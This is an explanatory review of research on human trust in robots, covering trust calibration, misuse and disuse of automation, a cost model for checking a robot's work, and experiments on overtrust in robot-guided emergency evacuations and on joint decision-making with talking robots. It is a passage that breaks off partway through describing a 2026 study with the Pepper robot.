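# Trust and joint decision-making between people and robots, in the laboratory and in everyday use

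## Trust, reliance and what it means to match them to a robot's ability

Trust is one of the main topics in human-robot interaction, the field that studies how people and robots work and live alongside each other. A person who shares a task with a robot has to keep deciding whether to follow its advice, let it act, check its work or take over, usually without fully knowing how it works or when it will fail. People rely partly on trust to make these decisions, and they sometimes get them wrong by leaving a machine alone when it needs stopping or refusing help from one that does the job well.

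Research on trust in robots took most of its ideas from other fields. Management researchers defined what it means for one employee to trust another, and researchers who studied autopilots and automated factories adapted that definition to machines. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) points out that robots differ from most other automation in that they move about, some resemble people or animals, and many act at a distance from their operator. In 2011 it was still unclear whether these differences change how people trust robots, because hardly anyone had directly compared trust in robots with trust in other automation.

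### Trust and reliance

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The person who trusts expects the other to do something that matters to them, and accepts the risk whether or not they can monitor or control the other. This willingness is distinct from actually taking the risk. People can also cooperate without trust. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague she distrusts if a powerful manager would punish him for harming her. Trust also requires more than predictability. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but that doesn't make employees willing to bring it to him.

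Robotics researchers still use this definition, but many prefer one written with machines in mind. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), call trust "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation involves uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. Lee and See chose the word "attitude" because of a model by the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this model, trust is an attitude, the willingness that Mayer and colleagues describe is an intention, and reliance is a behaviour.

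A car's navigation system, which Wisniewski and colleagues use as an example to compare the two definitions, also shows that trust and reliance do not always go together. A driver may trust the system but not use it for a ten-minute trip, because typing in the address is more trouble than it saves. Lost at night in a strange city, the same driver may follow directions from an old device she distrusts because it has misled her twice, since she has nothing better. Lee and See list other factors that can separate trust from reliance, including workload, confidence in one's own skill, and not having time to switch the machine on.

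Some scholars doubt that "trust" is the right word for robots. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues, 2025) sets out the sociological case for this doubt. On this account, trust between people binds both sides, and the trusted person takes on obligations and could betray the other. A robot can disappoint its user by breaking down, but it has no self-interest to pursue at the user's expense, so it cannot betray anyone. A sociologist might conclude that people only rely on robots, as they rely on a good tool. "Rely" here means judging a thing dependable, which Lee and See would count as an attitude. Wacquez and colleagues look for a middle way, treating trust as a practical, largely unreflective way of dealing with a situation.

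How much this objection matters depends on the kind of trust. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* (2025) describes a division between performance-based trust, which concerns whether the robot can do the job, and relation-based trust, which means accepting the robot as a social agent. The sociological argument is strong against relation-based trust but barely applies to performance-based trust, because trust as Lee and See define it requires only a machine that can help or fail to help. Wacquez and colleagues also point out that institutions design and deploy robots, and that people may have good reasons to trust or distrust those institutions, which robotics research has mostly ignored.

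### Matching trust to ability

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. Lee and See show it as a graph with the machine's capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability along the diagonal. The area above the diagonal is overtrust, and the area below it is what they call distrust and other researchers call undertrust.

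A person can be well calibrated on average and still trust too much or too little in particular cases, so Lee and See add two ideas. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in capability. A driver who trusts a navigation system about equally whether it is right 99% or 70% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. The driver might trust the system's maps but not its arrival times (functional specificity), and trust both less in a tunnel where the signal fades (temporal specificity).

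People who trust readily do not necessarily trust too much. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who measured how complacent people tended to be about automation and then had them watch for its failures. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the more complacent people caught 53.4% of the failures and the less complacent 18.7%. This result comes from one condition of one experiment, but research on trust between people similarly finds that those who trust readily tend to be better at predicting who deserves it.

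Lee and See name three things a person can base well-matched trust on: performance, meaning what the machine does and has done; process, meaning how it works; and purpose, meaning why its designers built it. Trust based on only one of these is fragile. Calibration must take account of purpose as well as competence, because a machine might be very good at a job that doesn't serve the person using it.

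*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) introduced the standard terms for inappropriate reliance. Misuse is relying on a machine when one should not, and disuse is failing to rely on it when one should. As an example of misuse, Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

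Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, and to designers who forget how rare the event being detected is. Suppose a fault occurs in one of every 1,000 inspections. An alarm that catches every fault, and wrongly sounds in 1% of the other inspections, will go off about eleven times per 1,000 inspections, and ten of those alarms will be false. Although the alarm is accurate by most standards, the operator will learn to ignore it. Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which managers and designers automate a function without regard to the effect on human performance and leave the operator the remaining tasks.

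Not every refusal to use a machine is disuse. Hancock and colleagues describe SWORD, an armed robot that the US military sent to Iraq in 2007. Soldiers never used it in the field because technical malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly. Hancock and colleagues offer this as an example of how hard robots can be to trust. It may be, but the soldiers' distrust may also have been well calibrated, given the danger of an armed robot moving unexpectedly. To call their refusal disuse, we would need to know how often the fault occurred and how much the robot would have helped.

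Automation bias is a common cause of misuse. It is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions and disregard contrary information, even when that information is correct. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, such as a driver who follows navigation directions into a closed road despite a barrier in plain view. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, as may happen to a crew that has stopped checking its position by other means. Researchers call the poor monitoring that often causes such omissions automation complacency.

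### Three ways to share a decision

What counts as relying on a robot depends on who acts and when. For example, a robot might sort parcels in a depot with a worker beside it.

Relying on a robot means different things depending on the robot's role. If a parcel-sorting robot only advises, it displays a suggested bin and the worker decides where to put the parcel. She relies on the robot when she uses that bin without reading the label. If the robot acts unless stopped, it announces the bin, waits three seconds and drops the parcel in. She relies on it by letting the three seconds pass. If the robot sorts parcel after parcel under her supervision until she takes over, she relies on it by leaving it in control.

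If the robot only advises, a worker who does nothing is not relying on it, and the parcel stays where it is. Under the other two arrangements, a worker who does nothing is relying on the robot, whether she trusts it or is looking at her phone. Inaction is therefore a poor guide to what someone thinks of a robot.

The work of intervening differs too. A worker with a veto has a short time to judge one announced action, while a supervisor has to notice without a prompt that something has gone wrong, then work out what is happening before she can put it right. Hancock and colleagues write that someone who trusts a robot enough to ignore it for long periods may struggle to regain a grasp of the situation. But a person who watches the robot constantly gets none of their own work done.

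In practice, reliance is seldom all or nothing, as Lee and See acknowledge. The worker might read every tenth label, or only the ones that look odd.

### When checking pays

Suppose a parcel in the wrong bin costs the depot 100. Checking a parcel's label costs 5 in working time and catches 95% of the robot's errors. If the robot missorts a share $p$ of parcels, not checking costs an average of $100p$ per parcel. Checking every parcel costs 5 each, plus an average of $5p$ for the errors that are missed. Checking is therefore cheaper when $95p$ is greater than 5, or when $p$ is above about 5.3%.

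| Robot's error rate | Cost of an error | Average cost per parcel, unchecked | Average cost per parcel, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10.00 | 5.50 |
| 1% | 100 | 1.00 | 5.05 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100.00 | 10.00 |

The worker should check the robot's work at an error rate of 10%, but not at 1%. The last row might describe a depot that ships urgent medicines. The robot is no worse than before, but an error now costs 10,000, so checking is well worth it again. It would remain worthwhile until the robot's error rate fell to about 0.05%, or one parcel in 1,900.

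In general, if a check costs $c$ and catches a share $d$ of errors, and an error costs $L$, checking is worthwhile when $p > c/(dL)$. Only $p$, the robot's error rate, describes the robot. A worker who correctly believes that the robot errs 1% of the time has perfectly calibrated trust in both depots, but she should rely on it in one and check it in the other. Calibrated trust therefore doesn't guarantee good reliance, but it helps. If a worker mistakes a 10% robot for a 1% robot and leaves it unchecked, which is misuse, the average cost per parcel is 10 instead of 5.50. If she mistakes a 1% robot for a 10% robot and checks it, the average cost is 5.05 instead of 1.

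The threshold also depends on how well the worker checks. If the worker has watched correct parcels go by all afternoon and now catches only half the errors, the threshold in the ordinary depot rises from 5.3% to 10%.

Specificity in trust can help more than any of this. Suppose the robot makes errors on 1% of parcels. Only 4% of parcels have handwritten labels, but the robot gets 20% of those wrong, so they account for most of its errors. A worker who checks only the handwritten labels incurs an average cost of 0.44 per parcel, compared with 1.00 for checking nothing and 5.05 for checking everything.

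All of this assumes that she knows the error rate, but in practice she has to learn it. Fifty correct parcels in a row are good evidence against a 10% error rate, since a robot that bad would manage such a run only about once in 200 tries. They are little help in telling a 1% rate from a 0.05% rate, which is the difference that matters in the medicine depot. Experience calibrates trust most slowly in places like the depot, where mistakes are rare and very serious. She would need to see several hundred parcels there and check each one, because she may never notice an error otherwise.

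### What moves trust, and how researchers measure it

Hancock and colleagues made the first major attempt to quantify what raises and lowers trust in robots. They sorted the possible influences into three groups: the robot, the person and the situation. They divided the robot group into performance, such as reliability and false alarms, and attributes, such as appearance, personality and how close the robot stands. They found 29 studies published between 1996 and 2010, of which ten had usable correlations and eleven had usable experimental comparisons.

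The correlation $r$ measures how closely trust varies with a factor. By the usual convention, 0.10 is small, 0.25 is medium and 0.40 is large. Cohen's $d$ is the difference in trust between two experimental groups, measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Factors | Correlation with trust (r) | Experimental effect on trust (d) |
|---|---|---|
| All factors | 0.26 | 0.71 |
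| Robot | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Robot: performance | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Robot: attributes | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Person | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Situation | 0.11 | 0.47 |

The robot's performance ranks highest in both columns, but some of these figures rest on very little evidence. The experimental result for performance comes from two studies, which agree closely. The experimental result for the person also comes from two studies, but one found practically no effect and the other a large negative one. Hancock and colleagues warn against reading the low figures for the person as proof that people's characteristics are unimportant, since hardly anyone had studied them.

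Hancock and a later team updated the analysis in *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021), which kept the three groups of influences (robot, person and situation) and found significant ones in each. *Between Fear and Trust* (2022) summarises the update as finding that the robot still mattered most, but that a user's personality, culture, expertise and comfort with robots now made a significant difference too. Kalluri's *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) reports the update's effect sizes second-hand, as correlations with trust of 0.60 for the robot's performance, 0.45 for its attributes, 0.22 to 0.27 for the person and 0.17 to 0.27 for the situation. The ranking fits the other accounts, but the exact values are less certain because Kalluri gives the number of studies behind them as 69 in one passage and 142 in another.

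These findings are about how much people trust robots, not how well their trust matches the robots' ability. It is encouraging that performance has the strongest effect, because well-calibrated trust has to follow performance. But people could adjust their trust correctly whenever a robot got better or worse and still trust it too much throughout. The effect of attributes is more worrying, because a friendlier face could raise trust without making the robot work any better.

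The situation can also affect trust and reliance in different ways. According to *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), demanding environments may lower trust because people struggle to follow what the robot is doing, while time pressure may lead them to over-rely on it without properly assessing what it can do.

Nearly all the trust measured in the 2011 analysis was self-reported, on a questionnaire given once, after people had met the robot. Questionnaires suit an attitude because people can be asked about it directly. But a single questionnaire at the end cannot show how trust rose or fell during the interaction, which is one reason researchers have begun to model trust mathematically. *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, a review by Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026), covers 101 papers on such models.

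Behavioural measures record whether people follow the robot's advice, how soon they step in, or how much they stake in a game where they can lose by trusting. Hancock and colleagues note that people who trust a robot less tend to intervene sooner, although what people say about trusting a robot doesn't always match how they act. Strictly speaking, most of these measures capture reliance rather than trust, so the driver lost at night would score as trusting.

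Researchers can also record bodily signals such as heart rate, sweating or, as Hancock and colleagues suggest, levels of the hormone oxytocin. They can track signals like heart rate continuously without interrupting the task, but a faster heart rate may result from distrust of the robot, excitement or physical exertion.

None of these instruments can detect overtrust on its own. Detecting it also requires measuring how well the robot performs on the same task in the same situation.

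## Following a guide robot in a building fire

A person leaving a burning building has little time to check a robot's advice, and bad advice could kill them. Roboticists took up this setting because guide robots might also save lives. *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a news release from the Georgia Tech Research Institute, explains that people often stay put when a fire alarm sounds, and sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit in favour of the entrance they know. Robots stationed in a high-rise could urge them to leave and point them to an exit. Because the robot only gives advice, an observer can tell whether a person relies on it by watching which way they go.

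### The Georgia Tech experiment

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged a fire in a campus building. They recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, and did not tell them what the research was about. Each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot, steered by a hidden researcher and with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, to a conference room. The robot led some volunteers straight there, but with others it first went into the wrong room and drove round in a circle twice.

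The volunteer sat in the conference room with the door closed, filling in a survey about robots and reading a magazine article, while the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was standing in the smoke, lit with red LEDs, its white arms pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The volunteer could go that way or leave through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs over it.

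All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. Robinette had expected those people to ignore it.

Each half of the experiment had only 13 people. If one person in five would abandon a robot that had got lost, a group of 13 would include no such person about 5.5% of the time ($0.8^{13} \approx 0.055$). So the experiment can't rule out a modest effect of the early errors, but it makes a large one very unlikely.

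The other 16 volunteers took part in variants meant to find out what would put people off. In one, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said that it had broken down. In another, it pointed during the fire to a dark room with furniture blocking the way in and no visible exit. Robinette gave the totals for all 42 volunteers to R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016): 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. Since everyone in the main experiment followed, the variants must account for the two who waited and the three who left, along with 11 who followed. (A later account by the same team counts one more person as having followed or waited.)

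Even when the robot pointed to the dark room, most people did not leave the way they had come in. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers' conclusion that the only way they found to stop people following the robot was to have it make errors during the emergency itself. This finding rests on very few people, as only five of the 16 did anything other than follow.

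It is also debatable whether the 26 people in the main experiment trusted the robot too much. The robot pointed them to a back exit, and the smoke was in the hallway they had come through, so a sensible person might have gone the same way without a robot. Following the robot's directions to the dark room is better evidence of overtrust because that room offered no way out.

### Why the researchers expected people to refuse

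Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, set out the theory behind the experiment. They treat following a robot as a gamble. In its simplest form, the risk is

$$R = L \times p$$

where $L$ is what the person loses if the robot guides them badly and $p$ is the probability that it will. A person follows if $R$ is below the level of risk they will accept. Watching the robot get lost should raise $p$, and in a fire $L$ is very large, so people should refuse.

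The theory applies only when following a good guide is better than going alone, going alone is better than following a bad guide, and the person realises that going alone is possible.

Simulations had supported this theory. In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Wagner and Howard, 2015), people recruited online steered a character through two computer mazes and chose before each one whether to have a robot guide. Some could earn a bonus of up to a dollar for getting out quickly. Others had no bonus but had to imagine an emergency in which they would survive only if they found the exit in time. When the robot had guided people badly in the first maze, the number who chose to follow it in the second fell by 50% in the emergency version and by 30% in the bonus version. Some people in the bonus version used the robot again although they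 no longer trusted it, because they thought a poor guide was better than none.

A later simulation was much more like the experiment in the smoke-filled hallway. A robot led people through a virtual office building to a meeting room by a needlessly long route, an emergency broke out, and the robot offered to guide them to an exit. Again, far fewer people accepted when the robot had guided them poorly. If following had also fallen by half in the real building, the chance of all 13 people following the robot that got lost would have been about 1 in 8,000, so the disagreement between the physical experiment and the simulations is unlikely to be due to chance.

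Besides the smoke and the real robot, the hallway experiment differed from the simulations in that the robot just pointed, without asking people whether they wanted a guide. The simulated robots did ask, which reminded people that they could say no.

### The Merced virtual-reality experiment

Filling a building with smoke for an experiment is slow and expensive, and an ethics board has to approve it. In *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022) say they moved the research into virtual reality because physical experiments are difficult and expensive. Virtual reality also let them test many more factors.

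*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes the scenario that their laboratory at the University of California, Merced, built with collaborators elsewhere. A participant first meets a physical robot, either humanoid or less human-like, which explains that the two of them will tour possible new campus buildings and give feedback on them. The participant then puts on a headset and sees a virtual copy of the laboratory they are sitting in, with the robot in the same place. Participants move through the virtual world by sliding their feet.

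Nothing goes wrong in the first building. The robot gives a short tour, reminds the participant that they may go anywhere, and follows them for two minutes while they explore. It later explains that any exit they can see leads out of the building. The researchers included this stage so that nobody would later follow the robot just because they thought the simulation required it.

In the second building the robot makes two obvious navigation errors. Then the participant hears gunshots and screams, sees a bystander shot dead, and is sprayed with glass from a breaking window. The robot asks the participant to follow it. It recommends hiding even though there are exits nearby, then heads for a distant exit close to the gunman, away from the doors other people have just escaped through. A separate group gets no guidance, and for them the robot announces an emergency and says it will power down.

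The team published results from about 300 university students in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior* in late 2026. The study kept the main features of the earlier design and added a fire. According to the Korean news report *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (Hong [홍], 2026), the virtual laboratory reproduced the real one down to a red stapler on a desk. In the fire scenario, a device around the participant's neck gave off a smell of smoke while a heater blew hot air. In the shooting scenario, participants heard screams and breaking glass that the researchers had recorded themselves.

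The robot took two wrong turns and admitted both. When the emergency began and the robot told people to follow it, 59% walked past a safe exit or hiding place towards the flames or the gunfire (69% with the humanoid and 49% with the other robot). When the robot shut down, every participant fled or hid.

| Experiment | Robot | Where it directed people | Who followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Tech, main | No errors beforehand | Back exit | 13 of 13 |
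| Georgia Tech, main | Got lost beforehand | Back exit | 13 of 13 |
| Georgia Tech, variants | Various faults | Back exit or dark room | 11 of 16 |
| Merced | Humanoid, two admitted errors | Towards fire or gunfire | 69% |
| Merced | Less human-like, two admitted errors | Towards fire or gunfire | 49% |
| Merced | Shut down | Nowhere | Nobody (all fled or hid) |

The Merced robots led people in virtual reality towards a danger they could see or hear, which gave them a much stronger reason to refuse than people had at Georgia Tech. The lower percentages therefore don't show that people trusted the Merced robots less, and the 59% is better evidence of overtrust than the unanimous result from 2016.

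The effect of the robot's shape is unlikely to be due to chance. If about 100 students met each robot and another 100 saw it shut down, the true gap between the two robots is probably between 7 and 33 percentage points. By a standard conversion, the observed gap of 20 points corresponds to a Cohen's $d$ of about 0.46, close to the effect of a robot's attributes on self-reported trust in Hancock and colleagues' 2011 analysis. But shape explains only part of the behaviour. Almost half the students followed the less human-like robot, and people in 2016 followed a robot that wasn't humanoid.

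The effect of the robot's errors is harder to judge. In the 2023 design, everyone who gets guidance has seen both errors, so there is no comparison group with a faultless robot. If the 2026 study kept that arrangement, it shows that two admitted errors don't stop most people from following, but not whether the errors made any difference, because a faultless robot might have led 59% or 90% of people into danger.

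### Did the participants think they were in danger?

No ethics board would let researchers put people in a real fire, and participants know this. Several of the Georgia Tech volunteers dismissed the risk as part of the experiment. Others said they saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. Someone who is sure that nothing bad can happen has nothing to lose by following a robot into a dark room, and may do it out of curiosity.

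The shutdown result is some evidence that the Merced students took the emergency seriously. If they had treated it as a joke, some of them would presumably have wandered about or stood and watched when the robot switched off, but they all fled or hid. This also shows that the students could find safety on their own, so those who followed the robot weren't simply lost. If the researchers assigned people to the conditions at random, it was the robot's guidance that sent most of the others towards danger.

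But a student who knew the flames weren't real and was playing along would also flee when alone and follow when a robot said "follow me", just as a person playing a video game runs from gunfire. The shutdown result shows that students took the scenario seriously enough to act it out, not that they believed they could get hurt. The shutdown also isn't neutral, because a robot that announces an emergency and then turns itself off more or less signals that people should look after themselves.

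The earlier simulations also count against the objection. People clicking through a maze at home knew they were safe, yet many stopped using a robot after it had failed once, so knowing that one is safe isn't enough to make a person follow a bad guide.

To give participants more at stake, the Merced team was adding a full-body suit in 2023 that would use electrical stimulation to make simulated injuries hurt. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeats a physical evacuation experiment in virtual reality to test whether people follow robots there as they do in a real building.

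Even if the objection is right, the direction of the bias is unclear. People with something to lose might check the robot's advice more carefully, or they might be so frightened that they check it less.

### Why people follow

Most proposed explanations start with stress. The Merced researchers argue that extreme stress narrows what people see and consider, and makes them want to stay close to others. Staying close is dangerous when the companion is a robot that makes mistakes. Wagner and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2018, citing evidence that people in emergencies become passive and accept most instructions. Many of the Georgia Tech volunteers said afterwards that they had not noticed the exit sign and had looked almost only at the robot.

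The stress explanation fits the difference between the smoke-filled hallway and the online mazes, but it fits less well with the volunteers who said they felt in no immediate danger and followed anyway. The students whose robot shut down were presumably frightened too, and they found exits and hiding places. So if stress is responsible, it must make people focus on a working robot rather than leave them unable to find a way out. The Merced system can record where people look and how far their pupils dilate, so it could show whether the most aroused participants are the ones who miss the exits.

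If people really didn't notice an alternative, then by the 2018 theory their decision had nothing to do with trust, as Wagner and colleagues concede. But the volunteers had walked in through the marked doorway less than an hour or so earlier, if the survey and article were as short as they sound. They almost certainly knew the doorway existed, though it may not have come to mind.

People may also follow the robot because they think it knows something they don't. Wagner said in 2016 that people seem to believe robots "know more about the world than they really do", and *Overtrust in the Robotic Age* (Wagner, Borenstein and Howard, 2018) raises the same idea. The belief is understandable, since a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" might well be connected to the building's smoke detectors. A volunteer could also reason that a robot which is bad at finding conference rooms may still be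 good at guiding people out of a fire. In Lee and See's terms, this would be trust with functional specificity. It would explain why errors during the fire put some people off when earlier errors did not, since only the later errors give much evidence of how well the robot handles fires. But it doesn't easily explain why people followed a robot after an experimenter had told them it was broken.

People also defer to robots when they have good reason to think the robot knows very little. Holbrook, Holman and Clingo (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied robot advice in simulated life-or-death decisions. The researchers warned people that the robot had limited abilities and could be wrong, and its advice was random. About two-thirds of people still changed their minds when the robot disagreed with them, according to UC Merced's news release *Study*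 (2024).

*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated evacuation in which a robot directed people one way while a crowd of animated characters went another. More people followed the robot when it explained its directions. An explanation can make a robot more persuasive without making it more accurate, so it is useful if the robot is right and the crowd is wrong, but could do harm if the robot is mistaken.

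Liking robots probably matters too. In the 2026 study, students who already liked robots were more likely to follow one into danger. This is only a correlation, and people who like robots may also think them more competent. The humanoid's advantage is ambiguous in the same way, because a human shape could make a robot seem friendlier, cleverer or both. In the 2023 design, participants rate how likable, intelligent and alive the robot seems before and after it makes its errors, which gives the researchers a way to separate liking from perceived intelligence.

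The Georgia Tech volunteers may also have been obeying the experimenters, who had asked them to follow a robot in the laboratory. When it reappeared in the smoke, they may have thought that following it was still their task, or that ignoring it would be rude. The researchers raised both possibilities in their 2016 paper. These explanations are more plausible because people have also done what robots asked when there was no emergency. Wagner and colleagues describe an experiment in which people threw books in the rubbish when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it gave the instruction over video. Students have also let a robot through a locked dormitory door.

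The Merced team tried to rule out this explanation by telling participants that they were free to roam. That helps, but the reminder came from the robot, and participants spent most of the time before the emergency following it around. A useful test would give the same bad directions through a loudspeaker or a lit arrow. If people obeyed those just as often, the cause would be the laboratory or the emergency rather than anything particular to robots.

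Finally, *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people in danger may shift responsibility onto the robot, much as bystanders leave it to one another to act. Holbrook says in *How I AI*, UC Merced's profile of the laboratory, that the team is studying when people stop feeling responsible because the robot is "in charge".

Asking people why they followed the robot doesn't establish whether they trusted it. At Georgia Tech, 81% indicated that following the robot meant they trusted it. Wagner and colleagues suspect that these people inferred their trust from having just followed it. If so, the questionnaire measured their reliance on the robot again, not the attitude behind it.

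The explanations lead to different remedies. If people follow the robot mainly because they like it, designers should make emergency robots look less human, as Holbrook recommends for some uses. If people fix on the robot and forget the exits, a plainer robot would still mislead them, and having the robot mention the other exits might help more. The simulated robots did this in effect by asking whether people wanted a guide. Robinette proposes that robots should recognise their own errors and tell people when not to trust them. The timing of such a warning seems to matter, since people followed a robot that an experimenter had earlier called broken. The shutdown result suggests that a guide robot that detects a fault during a fire could reasonably announce it and switch itself off. That would not help when the robot does not detect its error, as in these experiments.

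## Deciding together with a talking robot that makes mistakes

People who follow a guide robot through smoke have little chance to question it, but in calmer tasks they can ask a robot for its reasons and argue with it. The robot can also explain itself or apologise when something goes wrong. Several experiments have examined whether these conversations improve decisions, and how a talking robot's mistakes affect people's trust in it.

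### Planning a search with a robot

In *A study measuring the impact of shared decision making* (Azhar and Sklar, 2016), 60 people, nearly all undergraduates, played a treasure hunt with a robot. The robot drove around an arena that the player couldn't see and sent back pictures. It lost energy whenever it moved, used its sensors or sent data, so it could not search every room. The team won points for identifying treasures correctly and lost points for wrong guesses.

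Each game involved deciding which rooms to search, in what order, and whether a picture showed a treasure. Everyone played with two robots, Mary and Fiona, and half the players started with Mary. With Mary, the player made all three decisions, and the robot worked out only how to drive from one room to the next. With Fiona, the player and the robot each made a plan. They settled any differences through messages on a screen, where the player clicked on set replies.

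Fiona's messages came from computational argumentation, a technique in which a program can assert only what it has stored as fact or can derive from stored facts by fixed rules. The program marks each claim, such as that a particular route is best, as true, false or unknown. It also estimates the player's view from the player's replies, then compares the two. If they agree, there is nothing to discuss, and if they disagree, the program starts a persuasion dialogue. If only one side has an answer, the other asks for it. If neither does, they look for one together.

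One player, for example, wanted to search rooms 3, 4, 6 and 5 in that order, while Fiona's plan was 4, 5, 6 and 3. The program pointed out the conflict and let the player agree, disagree or ask why. The player asked why and agreed after Fiona replied that its route had a lower cost. If the player had disagreed, Fiona would have followed the player's route. Azhar and Sklar let people make the final decision partly because, in the real world, a person is legally responsible for what a robot does. Fiona therefore only advises on the route, and a player relies on its advice by clicking "agree".

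The effect sizes below are Cohen's $d$ values converted from Azhar and Sklar's test statistics. They are approximate because the conversion treats all answers as independent, although each player gave several.

| Measure | With Fiona, compared with Mary | Approximate effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent planning | Longer | 1.4 |
| Time spent searching | Shorter | 0.9 |
| Distance driven | Shorter | 1.0 |
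| Game score | Higher | 0.7 |
| Trust in the robot | Higher | 0.8 |
| Ease of collaborating | Higher | 0.5 |
| Understanding of the task | Higher | 0.8 |
| Sense of success | No clear difference | 0.3 |
| Effort of communicating | No clear difference | 0.1 |
| Mental demand | No clear difference | 0.1 |

Azhar and Sklar had expected players to find Fiona more tiring, much as a colleague with opinions can be more tiring than one who just does as you ask. Players did not report this, and most preferred Fiona even for simple tasks. They also trusted Fiona more without clearly feeling more successful, so some of the extra trust may have come from seeing how the robot reached its plan, which Lee and See would call trust based on process.

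It is less clear that sharing the decision improved performance. Fiona calculated efficient routes with a standard path-planning algorithm, whereas Mary's players had to plan by eye from a map that gave no distances. The calculation alone could explain the shorter drives, and perhaps some of the higher scores. A fairer comparison would show Mary's players the same calculated route without dialogue.

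Trust was about the same whether people played with a physical robot (27 people) or a simulated one (33). This is weak evidence about the effect of embodiment, because the physical robot drove around in the next room and players followed it through the same screen as those with the simulated robot.

Fiona's advice on routes was also good, so players who trusted Fiona more than Mary were probably right to. The experiment doesn't show how they would have responded to a robot that argued just as fluently for a bad route.

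### Odd requests from a faulty robot

People can think less of a robot for its mistakes and still do what it asks. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), a home robot behaved correctly with some people and made obvious mistakes with others. It then asked them to do odd things, such as throw away someone else's unopened letters or pour orange juice into a pot plant. People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but its faults made little difference to whether they did as it asked. The request itself mattered more, including whether people could undo the result.

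This may not be overtrust, because people can follow a strange request without relying on the robot's ability. Pouring juice into a plant requires no skill from the robot, so its earlier mistakes gave people little reason to refuse. As at Georgia Tech, they may also have complied out of politeness or a wish to obey the experimenters.

Mistakes do not always make a robot less likeable. The World Economic Forum's *We find faulty robots more likeable. This is why* (2017) describes an experiment in which people noticed a robot's errors but liked it more than a flawless version, and did not consider it significantly less intelligent. Robohub's *People favour expressive, communicative robots over efficient and effective ones* (2016) reports a study of BERT2, a humanoid assistant, which suggested that people may trust an expressive robot more even if it makes mistakes, and that some might even lie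 to a robot to spare its feelings. Such findings encouraged the idea that people judge a robot's failures less harshly when it is friendly.

### Pepper, expressive and still

A July 2026 study by Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, casts doubt on that idea. It compared how people respond when an expressive robot and an impassive one make the same kinds of mistake. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. For half of them, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh" while listening. For the other half, it stayed still and gave none of these signals, though the content of its speech was the same. A hidden operator controlled both versions.

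In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, each man had three interactions with Pepper, which began with four minutes of small talk about subjects such as travel or superpowers. Two joint decisions followed. In one, the man imagined being stranded on a desert island and chose the most useful of three items, then Pepper argued for a different one. In the other, he ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's critique and could then revise his ranking.

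Pepper kept to the subject and gave sound reasons in the first two interactions. In the third, its errors were breaches of conversational norms rather than mechanical faults: it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, asked the man to repeat himself and defended its choices with illogical arguments.

The researchers took four kinds of measurement:

- **Influence:** they coded video recordings for how often a man changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion.
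- **Self-reported trust:** the men filled in a questionnaire on trust and rapport after each interaction.
- **Oxytocin:** saliva samples at three points in the session gave levels of this hormone, which is best known for its role in bonding between partners, and between parents and children.
- **Brain activity:** a sensor on the forehead tracked oxygen levels in the front of the brain while the men talked and moved normally. The technique is called functional near-infrared spectroscopy.

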